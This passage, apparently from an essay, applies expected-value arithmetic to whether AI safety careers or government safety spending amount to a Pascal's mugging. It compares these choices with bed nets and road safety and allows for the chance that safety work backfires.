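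Many defenders of AI safety answer more briefly that there is no mugging, because they put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, which is not tiny. This confuses the baseline risk, which is the chance that a catastrophe happens, with the difference-making probability, which is the chance that a given action prevents it. Suppose astronomers have found an asteroid with a 50% chance of destroying the Earth, and a stranger offers to deflect it by magic in exchange for a wallet. The chance that handing over the wallet prevents the disaster is still practically zero, so doing it would be as foolish as paying the original mugger.

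The 10% estimate is a better answer when the question is what a government should do. The objection that a country should ignore AI because catastrophe is too improbable is about the baseline probability, and 10% is a good reply if the country could plausibly lower it. A country with laws, research budgets and influence over the largest AI companies probably could, but that does not mean one of its citizens could.

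Some people who accept this correction argue that an individual's chance isn't tiny either, because the outcome is still open and almost anyone is within about four introductions of a president or the head of an AI company. But each person in the chain would have to persuade the next. If each of the four has a 10% chance of doing so, the message gets through one time in 10,000, and if the chance is 1%, one time in 100 million. Even then, it would have to change a decision that would otherwise have led to catastrophe.

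### One person's career

Consider a graduate who is choosing between AI safety research and a better-paid job. In the better-paid job she would give $20,000 a year to buy bed nets. Over 40 years that is $800,000, which saves about 200 lives. To save as many in expectation among the 8 billion people now alive, her research would have to lower the risk of extinction by

200 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 40 million

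If 10,000 researchers together lower the risk by one percentage point, each lowers it by one in a million on average, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation. But the first researchers probably take the most useful projects, and someone else might do the job nearly as well if she turned it down. If she adds a tenth of the average, she lowers the risk by one in 10 million and saves 800 lives in expectation, four times as many as the nets would.

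This assumes that her work helps, but safety research can also backfire. Suppose her research would change the risk by one in 10 million in one direction or the other, and she is 60% confident that it would lower it. The expected number of lives saved falls to

800 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 160

which is fewer than the nets would save. She needs to be at least 62.5% confident to prefer the research. People who work in the field disagree about which projects make things worse, so that is a real test, and it has nothing to do with whether p(doom) is 5% or 50%.

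If she passes it, she still faces an uncomfortable choice, because the nets will almost certainly save about 200 people and the research will almost certainly save none. The choice would not be a mugging in the original sense, since she would have evidence of the danger and some reason to think her work reduces it. Someone who refuses to act on a one in 10 million chance of making a difference could still choose the nets without denying that the danger is serious or that the field as a whole is worth funding.

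### A government's $10 billion

Suppose the American government is considering spending $10 billion on AI safety over ten years. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious valuation of lives saved, the programme would justify its cost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by at least one in 65,000. If the estimate of that reduction were sound, acting on it would not be a Pascal's mugging, since one in 65,000 is far above the one in a million that safety engineers act on.

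Suppose that the programme would lower the risk by one in 10,000 if it goes well and raise it by the same amount if it goes badly. It might go badly if a licensing system left one careless company in control, for example, or if rival countries took the programme as a sign of a race and hurried their own work. If the chance of success is 60%, the expected reduction is

(0.6 − 0.4) × 1/10,000 = 1 in 50,000

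and the programme narrowly passes. At 55% it is one in 100,000, and the programme fails.

Passing the test does not make the programme the best use of the money. If the government could instead make roads safer at a cost of $1 million per life, $10 billion would save 10,000 Americans. Leaving discounting aside, the AI programme would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills five in every nine people by about one in 18,000 to save as many. At 60% confidence it doesn't lower the chance by that much, so the roads should come first. If the government counted foreigners equally and could spend the whole sum on bed nets at $4,000 a life, it would save 2.5 million people. The AI programme would then need to lower the risk of extinction by one in 3,200 to match that.

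A government can improve its odds in ways that the graduate mostly can't. It can begin with work unlikely to backfire, such as testing new systems for dangerous abilities, and stop funding projects that seem to be making things worse. If this raised the chance of success from 60% to 80%, the expected reduction would be about one in 17,000, slightly better than the roads.
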